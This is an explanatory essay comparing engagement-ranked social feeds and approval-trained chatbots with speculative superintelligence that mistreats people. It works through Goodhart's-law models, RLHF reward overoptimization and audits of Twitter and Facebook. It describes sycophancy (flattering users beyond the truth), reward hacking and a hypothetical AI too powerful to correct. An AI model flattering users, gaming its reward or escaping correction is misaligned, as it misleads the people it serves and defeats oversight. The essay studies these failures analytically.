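# Engagement Optimization and Sycophancy as Evidence About How Advanced AI Might Mishandle Human Welfare

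## What is being compared, and what does distorted care mean?

Companies use machine learning to tune both social media feeds and AI chatbots, using signals from their users. A feed on X or TikTok selects posts by how likely a particular person is to keep scrolling, click or reply. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained partly on which of its answers get a thumbs-up. Companies use these countable signals in place of a direct measure of whether the person ends up better off, because nobody has such a measure that a computer could read after every post or answer.

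Some writers on AI risk think these products offer a small preview of a possible future in which a superintelligence keeps people alive and attends to them closely, but in a way they would not want. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including planning and persuasion. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies intend to build AI within the coming decade that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.

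### How a feed learns what keeps people scrolling

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items in a user's feed. One of the first, in the 1990s, relied on readers of the discussion network Usenet to rate each post with a single keystroke. Most people will not rate everything they read, so designers turned to signals that users leave without effort, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts from a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff. These signals are called engagement and include recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

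The social network X (2026) publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes the steps easy to follow. The system keeps a history of what each user has liked, answered and shared. When the user opens the app, it gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network, and throws out duplicates, stale posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the user's history together with each candidate and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions. Most are welcome from the company's point of view (a like, a reply, a repost, lingering over the post). A few are unwelcome, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. A simple formula turns the estimates into one number:

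score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights. After some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the highest-scoring posts appear at the top. Whatever the user does next is added to the history.

In an invented example of the formula, a like counts for 1, a reply for 5 and a block for −20. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so its score is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. Post B is more provocative and has a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a block, so its score is 0.04 + 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.21. Post B ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and four times as likely to block its author. Different weights, which someone at the company has to choose, could reverse the order.

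Engineers train the neural network in this design to predict accurately, not to hold attention. The pull toward engagement comes from the ranking step, which always favours the highest score. People outside the system add to that pull. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* describes thousands of engineers working to raise metrics such as clicks and time spent, and the people who write posts adapt to whatever the feed favours.

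Other platforms also rank posts by engagement but measure it differently. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that YouTube ranked videos mainly by expected watch time, and Facebook ranked posts by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. He explains that a platform may want advertising revenue, contented users or perhaps a healthier public debate, but those goals don't determine which post a computer should show one person at one moment. Companies use engagement instead because they get feedback on every post.

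### How an assistant learns what earns a thumbs-up

An assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from a vast body of writing. The model is then trained further to help users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the typical steps of this further training. Developers first show the model many examples of good responses. Then they give it a prompt, let it write several responses, rate them, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine signals of whether a response is correct, helpful, and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as one of these signals.

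When the ratings are based on human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the first model's answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this at Meta that uses feedback from ordinary users, whereas most RLHF uses paid raters. Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold an answer to attach a heart to it, and they do so for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a label for whether the user left a heart. They oversampled the answers with hearts,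 because these are so rare, until they made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a reward model on this data to estimate how likely a new answer is to get a heart.

To train the assistant, the researchers then had it write four candidate answers to each request. The reward model scored them, and the researchers used the selected answer to update the assistant, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They also trained it for helpfulness and safety, each with its own reward model based on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Han and colleagues call the hearts "practical proxies" and say they are not optimizing satisfaction itself. They name recommender systems as an inspiration, so the two cases are connected as well as similar.

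Feeds and assistants still differ in ways that matter later. A feed chooses among posts that people have already written, whereas training an assistant changes the system that writes. Approval, a favourable judgement by a user or a paid rater, is also different evidence from engagement. A reader may linger over a post that disgusts her, and the feed still counts that time as engagement. A heart is at least a deliberate sign of liking, but it tends to come within moments of reading, from someone who often can't yet know whether the advice was good. An assistant can win approval by answering well or through sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what truth or the user's interests warrant.

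The line between approval and engagement is not sharp in practice. Han and colleagues mention that a developer might also train on whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. Both signals measure engagement rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement and approval are both proxies, measurable quantities that developers optimize in place of what they actually want. These proxies can be sensible, since people do click on things that interest them and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Problems arise when the proxy and the goal diverge. Early news recommenders, for example, treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait to the difference between clicks and value.

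The gap does little damage as long as nobody acts on the number. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

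Both wordings leave open how bad the failure is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which pushing it further does harm. Under the weak form, further work on optimizing a feed would do nothing for its users, while under the strong form it would leave them worse off than if the engineers had stopped earlier. AI researchers use the term "overoptimization" for pushing a proxy past the point where harm begins. The worry about a superintelligence that looks after people badly depends on something like the strong form.

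### Distorted care and its neighbours

Distorted care is attention to people that aims at a wrong or incomplete version of their good. "Care" here describes what a system steers toward and implies nothing about feelings. On his site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines humans asking an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries to do this, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so the vast numbers of minds it creates have something like severe mental illness, even though they meet its standard for happiness.

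Distorted care is easy to confuse with three other ways a powerful AI might hurt people. One is indifference. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes people apart or leaves them to starve because it has a use for the materials. Another is malice, where the suffering is itself the aim, as when a dictator builds an AI to torment his opponents. The third is simple error. A medical AI whose goals match the patient's exactly may still prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy.

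One way to tell error from distorted care is to ask whether learning more would correct the system's behavior. The medical AI would change the prescription once it learned of the allergy. An AI with a warped idea of happiness could know every fact about the minds it had made, including that they begged it to stop, and still carry on, and better information would only help it pursue that idea more efficiently.

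Tomasik's example also belongs to a broader category called near-miss outcomes, which are futures where a powerful AI's values resemble human values but lack or distort something essential. Unlike in aviation, where nobody is hurt in a near miss, people here come to harm because the builders aimed at human values and almost succeeded. An AI that only made paperclips would at least have no reason to fill the universe with unhappy minds. Some near misses look like malice rather than distorted care, though. Reducing Suffering also describes a toy case in which an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a stray fault reverses the sign and the AI tries to minimize everything people value.

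People could disagree about which of these categories today's products belong in. A feed that ranks purely by predicted clicks seems closer to indifference, since it accounts for the person only as a source of clicks. An assistant trained on approval is a better candidate for distorted care, because a thumbs-up is a person's judgement, however hasty, that the answer was good. Most writers who compare these products with superintelligence treat the two together, which may be a mistake.

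### Three claims of increasing strength

Vendrov and Nixon made an early version of the comparison when they proposed working on recommender systems partly as practice for alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue what people actually want. People have since used feeds and flattering chatbots to support at least three different conclusions, and it helps to distinguish them.

1. Proxies for human welfare fail under optimization.
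2. AI developers tend to choose such proxies, and notice the failure late.
3. A superintelligence trained in similar ways would preserve people but treat them badly.

These three claims are the standard for the sections that follow. The first is about measures, and testing it fairly requires independent evidence of how people are doing to compare with the clicks or hearts. Even this claim can't be taken for granted. Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote of addiction, damaged relationships and radicalization, then added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was weak and speculative.

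The second claim is about companies and the people in them. It would hold if developers kept doing what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and recognised the problem only afterwards. But failures that engineers catch before launch rarely make the news, so the public record probably makes developers look slower to recognise problems than they are.

The third claim requires much more to be true. Developers would have to train a superintelligence on something like approval or engagement. The training would have to give it aims close to what they rewarded, and those aims would have to require living people. It would also have to be too powerful for anyone to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among those who worry most about superintelligence, doubt that things would go this way at all. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*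 describes an AI preserving a humanity that it has edited to its own taste, but they offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

Evidence for the first claim is therefore not yet evidence for the third. We would expect to see feeds that raise clicks and leave users miserable in a world where a later superintelligence keeps people as pets it understands badly, in one where it kills everyone, and quite possibly in one where developers learn from their early products and things go well. Since such feeds fit all of these futures about equally, observing them does little to tell us which future is likely. To bear on the third claim, a finding has to provide evidence about what happens as systems grow more capable, or about what kind of aim this training produces.

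## Why can raising a measure of welfare make people worse off?

A company that starts from a random feed or an untrained chatbot will probably help its users at first by raising clicks or thumbs-up. Researchers have mathematically modeled three explanations for why such a measure can later keep rising while welfare falls. The measure may omit something people care about, people's behavior may not reflect what they want, or the measure may be badly wrong about a few unusual cases, which optimization then picks out. The mathematics makes it easier to see which assumptions each explanation requires.

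### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who can change the world only through a machine. L attributes describe the state of the world, and the designer wants more of each. Every attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources, and each has a minimum value. The designer can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The machine then gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum. It is not designed to reduce the omitted attributes.

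Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the machine had stopped with an omitted attribute above its minimum. It could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy counts, so it had not reached a final state.

For example, suppose welfare is ln a + ln b + ln c, where a, b and c are amounts of three goods and ln is the natural logarithm. For a feed, a might be entertainment, b news from friends and c sleep. With a logarithm, each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before, and running very low on any good is very bad. The three amounts can't add up to more than 12, none can fall below 0.1, and the proxy counts only ln a + ln b.

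| Stage | (a, b, c) | Proxy | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (2, 2, 2) | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Spare resources used up | (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | 3.57 | 1.26 |

At the start, six of the twelve units are idle. The machine puts them into a and b, and everyone is better off. After that it can raise a and b only by taking from c. At (5, 5, 2), a small transfer from c to a adds welfare at a rate of 1/5 and removes it at a rate of 1/2, and the net loss grows as c shrinks. The last stage raises the proxy by 0.35 and lowers welfare by 2.65. Once c drops below about 0.23, people are worse off than before the machine started. Somebody who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout, though more slowly towards the end.

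The argument holds only if the goods compete. If keeping c used no resources, or if c rose whenever a and b rose, the machine would gain nothing by lowering it. Even when the goods compete, Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the floor on c were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the machine would finish at (5.75, 5.75, 0.5) with welfare of 2.81, which is still higher than at the start, though much of the earlier gain would be lost.

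Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy is certain to leave welfare at or below a given level u, whichever attributes the proxy contains and however the machine optimizes it. The set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. Since u can be any number, the damage has no limit if the floors are low enough. With a floor of 0.01 in the example, welfare ends at −1.02.

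Compactness fails if the goods are perfect substitutes. Suppose welfare were a + b + c. It would rise from 6 to 12 as the machine used up the spare resources, then stay at 12 as c shrank, because each added unit of a would make up for a lost unit of c. Omitting c from the proxy would then do no harm. So the theorem applies to goods that can't replace one another without limit. Sleep seems to be one of these, since no amount of entertainment makes up for getting none.

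Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimize revenue and engagement quality. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, including those that contain community well-being. Optimizing community well-being would therefore not prevent the decline in this model if the metrics still left out other attributes and nobody changed them.

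The designer does better if she can intervene. One remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the worked example, it would then stop at (5, 5, 2). Such a machine would be hard to build because it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to update the proxy during optimization. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the world and either switches the machine off or gives it a new proxy, made up of the attributes that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources. Theorem 3 shows that raising this proxy raises welfare, at least close to the current state, and the designer can keep making progress by repeating the procedure. At (5, 5, 2), another unit of c adds more welfare than another unit of a or b, so she would switch the proxy to c alone. If the machine takes what it needs equally from a and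 b, the world reaches (4, 4, 4), where welfare is 4.16, the highest possible. She then has to step in again, because the new proxy omits a and b and would eventually deplete them.

This guarantee needs several further assumptions. The machine must not destroy resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps the proxy. Otherwise it might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain, and the designer's safest choice would be to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and must not interfere with her ability to change its proxy. Finally, she must know which attributes matter most at each point. A company that reweights its feed every month might come close to meeting the conditions on speed and control, but a superintelligence might well not.

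A proxy can also give an attribute the wrong weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. One of Wang and Huang's examples is sycophancy. If raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the AI will put too much effort into pleasing users. In the example with three goods, suppose the proxy included c at a tenth of its proper weight. The machine would end near (5.71, 5.71, 0.57), with welfare of 2.93. People would get much less than the best possible outcome but more than they started with. Wang and Huang similarly prove that the AI falls short of the best it could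 have done with its resources. Their theorem doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off than before the AI arrived.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach that stronger conclusion for highly capable machines that pursue a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, a weak machine can't do much damage. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls just falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to achieve it. They also prove that the same proxy yields valuable outcomes when the machine's capability is limited by the right amount. To make the proxy safe without such a limit, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. They note that most known cases of machines gaming their objectives have been benign and that people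 could typically fix the objective.

The catastrophes in this model look more like the result of indifference than of distorted care. The machine produces a world with almost nothing of value because its goal has too little to do with what people want. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is also indifferent, at least to whatever the proxy omits.

### A host who keeps refilling the chips

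*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. She ate them in either case, so a host who assumes from this that she wants more may make her worse off while trying to please her.

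In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the user then sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. While it is interested, it gains an average value of v from each item, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For each item she sees, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

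A visit therefore has two phases. In the first she is getting something out of the app, and it lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives two formulas:

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session but lowers the user's welfare, and the platform can observe only the session. The user's reflective self foresees this and stays away if the expected welfare of a visit is negative.

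The table below shows this calculation for W = 1 and q = 0.5. In one column, v stays at 3. In the last column, content that appeals to the impulsive self is also better, so v = 3 + 2p.

| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | Welfare if v = 3 | Welfare if v = 3 + 2p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | stays away | 0.2 |
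| 0.9 | none | stays away | stays away |

With v fixed at 3, every increase in engagement makes the user worse off. The platform keeps raising p because sessions keep getting longer, and its best result, six items, comes exactly when the user gets nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. If the platform raises p one more step, the user quits altogether (goes "cold turkey", in their words), which a platform that measured happiness by session length would not expect.

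The last column is probably closer to real content, where gripping things are often also good. Engagement and welfare rise together up to p = 0.5 and then diverge, so no single judgment about engagement holds for the whole range.

The platform can't tell from session length alone whether longer sessions make the user better off. Suppose it had left moreishness at zero and instead found content that held the user's real interest for longer, with q = 5/6 and v = 3. The average session would again be six items, but her welfare would be 12 instead of 0.

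Moreishness is one of two ways in which the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user. The other can arise even when users don't act on impulse, because engagement also favours content that takes longer to satisfy people and is worth less per item. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. One short video is worth 5 to her and tells her all she needs, for a net gain of 4. A drawn-out series is worth 1.5 per episode and keeps her for four episodes on average, for a net gain of 2. A platform that maximizes session length will show her the series, and she will deliberately watch it if the platform offers nothing better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that at least one of these two differences must be present whenever maximizing engagement conflicts with maximizing welfare. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable,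 maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

This model is the closest formal match to distorted care, because the platform attends to the user and tries to give her what she wants. However, the company's own failing is an honest error, since it would change course if it could see its users' welfare. Its engineers turned that error into a fixed aim by giving the ranking software session length as a target, and the software would keep lengthening sessions whatever anyone learned about the users.

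The platform might detect the mistake with other evidence, but not with more engagement data of the same kind. It could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference is exactly p/(1 − p). It could also check whether longer sessions coincide with fewer people opening the app, which would suggest high moreishness. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out where engagement can be trusted. Minimizing regret would also be a poor target, since people who never visit have nothing to regret.

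Some of the model's assumptions may understate the problem. It assumes that users correctly predict their own loss of control and are free to leave, which is the only reason expected welfare never falls below zero. Someone who underestimated the app's pull would keep returning even though it made them worse off. The model also treats tastes and habits as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that an app makes people more impulsive over time. But the model may also overstate the problem, because it treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Critics of paternalism could object that an evening of silly videos isn't a mistake just because the person would have planned it differently that morning.

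### When the proxy is badly wrong about a few cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a proxy measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, whatever its source. They treat optimization as selecting the options with the highest M from a large set, first the top 10%, then the top 1%, and so on. They work out what happens to G as the selection gets stricter.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 videos whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each video's score equals its quality, except that a glitch adds 50 points to ten randomly chosen videos. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, so most people would call the score a good measure. A video picked at random has an average quality of 5. The top 2,000 by score average about 9, and the top 100 about 9.5. But the top ten are the ten with the glitch, and their quality averages about 5. Selecting only the top ten is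 therefore no better than picking at random, even though the average score rose each time the selection became stricter.

The effect depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, so a few people own many thousands of times the average. When two light-tailed quantities add up to something very large, both are usually fairly large. But when one has a much heavier tail than the other, a very large sum nearly always comes from an extreme value of that one. If the error has the much heavier tail, selecting only for very high values of M therefore mostly finds extreme errors.

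El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of this for several distributions. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top options fades extremely slowly, and stricter selection keeps helping. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, G rises to a plateau and further optimization doesn't help. If the error follows a power law, as wealth roughly does at the top, G rises and then falls sharply back to its level without selection. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, M becomes an excellent guide to G among the top options.

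They draw a rough warning from the heavy-tailed case. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting any group smaller than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, and in the example with the glitch, selection kept helping well past the rule's limit. But the rule still shows that a high overall correlation is weak evidence of how measure and goal relate at the extremes.

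These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so a glitch is as likely to hit a good video as a bad one. Under that assumption, selection can lose its gains but can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a better option is always more likely to score high. Selection does worse than random only if the errors favour bad options. If the ten glitches had all hit the ten worst videos, the top ten by score would have been the worst in the collection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more likely for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

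El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever she has already seen. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates this effect, which they treat as a form of addiction. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the highest true score of any setting was 56,539. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

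Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso apply similar reasoning to RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers hope that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model will limit the damage from errors in the reward model. If those errors have a heavy tail, the penalty may not help. A model could behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally write an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores as extremely good. Its average reward would be huge and its measured drift tiny, but its answers would be no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers.

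The researchers then examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which seems encouraging. But earlier experiments had found that heavy optimization against small reward models makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes light-tailed errors, zero on average, about middling ones. Strong optimization then achieves nothing, because the highest scores go to middling answers, the only ones whose scores can be raised by error.

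*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens when the error in a measure depends on the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the paper finds that dependence changes little. The correlation between the measure and the goal disappears at high values of the measure, but the goal keeps rising, which the paper calls the benign form of the law. The paper also gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, which reverses the usual rule that heavier tails are worse. Predicting the effect of optimization therefore requires knowing which options have extreme errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

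### What the theorems leave open about real products

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models for a real feed or chatbot. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) concede this about the tail results, which researchers have proved only for specific families of distributions. Finding the tail of the error requires knowing the true goal, and if developers could write that down, they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues still argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy doesn't constrain, and they want a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. This seems premature, because we can't infer how likely any failure is from the number of ways to fail, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't show clearly heavy tails. Two models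 are very little evidence, though, and light tails wouldn't rule out harmful dependence.

The theorems are also mostly about the limit, where optimization continues until the proxy can't rise any further. Real companies stop well before that, because engineers run out of ideas, users leave or a new product takes priority. In the example with three goods, a company that stopped at (5, 5, 2) would have helped its users a great deal despite using an incomplete proxy. Theorem 2 guarantees an eventual decline but gives no way to tell from the proxy when it will start. Companies also change their proxies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results show that this can make a large difference.

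Each model also represents welfare on a single scale. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only one designer's preferences and leave combining many people's preferences to future work. A feed has millions of users and a company with its own interests, and a change that harms some of them may help others.

The mathematics can show that a rise in engagement doesn't prove people are better off, but establishing that they are worse off takes independent evidence, such as audits that compare what a feed shows people with what they say they want.

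## Did ranking feeds by engagement serve the people who used them?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people more of what they said they wanted. The February 2023 study had 806 participants in the United States who used Twitter (renamed X later that year) at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline and covered the screen while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. More than half took part more than once, producing 1,730 sets of ratings.

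For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the opposing side and whether it changed their feelings about people on the left and right.

The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because it shows tweets from the accounts each user chose to follow, without ranking them by engagement. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either timeline, so only the additional angry tweets in the ranked timeline are evidence against the algorithm.

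| Average rating | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Change in feelings about the reader's political opponents (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
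| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here measures how much users' averages varied in the chronological timeline. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but not all of them are large. The largest, in the anger authors expressed, is a fifth of a point on a five-step scale. The difference in anger was larger among political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations.

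Readers reported more of all four emotions with the ranked timeline, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back.

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked timeline than with the chronological one. The ranking therefore raised the company's proxy but hardly changed users' satisfaction with what they saw. This looks more like the weak form of Goodhart's law than the strong one. Political tweets are the exception, because the algorithm chose ones that people wanted less than those they would have seen without it. Even so, the average rating of the political tweets it chose was well above zero, so readers wanted to see more of them than they rejected.

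The audit could understate the algorithm's effect because it compared the timelines at a single moment, after years of ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted. It could also overstate the effect, because participants had to consider each tweet in turn, and in ordinary use they might have scrolled past the ones that annoyed them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

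A later study of X measured users' values rather than their opinions of particular tweets. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on 19 values, including humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The article adds that the feed moves further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. Such a trend would be important evidence about more capable systems, but comparing two existing feeds can't establish it.

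People who react to posts may also have different preferences from those who only read them. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing political opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. Yet a broader sample of Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets. A feed that learns from likes may therefore serve the tastes of the most active users at the expense of everyone else.

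### Ranking by stated preference had a cost too

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one, and it left readers happier.

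However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Compared with the engagement-ranked timeline, it also produced no statistically significant improvement in how readers felt about the two sides. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reinforce in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group.

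This result comes from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. People might well welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also found that breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility made the timeline much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. They cite earlier research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to users' own racial or religious group, so politics may be a special case.

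Whether the bias fails the user is debatable. Someone who asks for fewer tweets from her political opponents may be getting exactly what she wants, and most of the harm may fall on her fellow citizens. But she might regret her choice if she learned how one-sided her picture of the other party had become. Stated preferences, like engagement, are a proxy, and they can leave out other people's interests and what the user would want if she knew more.

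### Are people happier without Facebook or Instagram?

Ratings of tweets don't measure how people's lives are going. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, came closer by paying people to stay off the platforms. Before the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. They randomly chose 27% of them to stay off for six weeks for $150, while the rest stayed off for only the first week for $25. Since everyone knew the study was about quitting, the two groups were less likely to answer differently just to please the researchers.

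At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, the six-week Facebook group was better off by 0.060 standard deviations and the six-week Instagram group by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 52nd. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

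The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is weaker. The experiment measured 61 outcomes, and some of them would probably look significant by luck. After correcting for this, Allcott and colleagues get a p-value of 0.14 for Instagram, above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance. They also found larger effects for some groups, such as women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, but they hadn't planned those comparisons.

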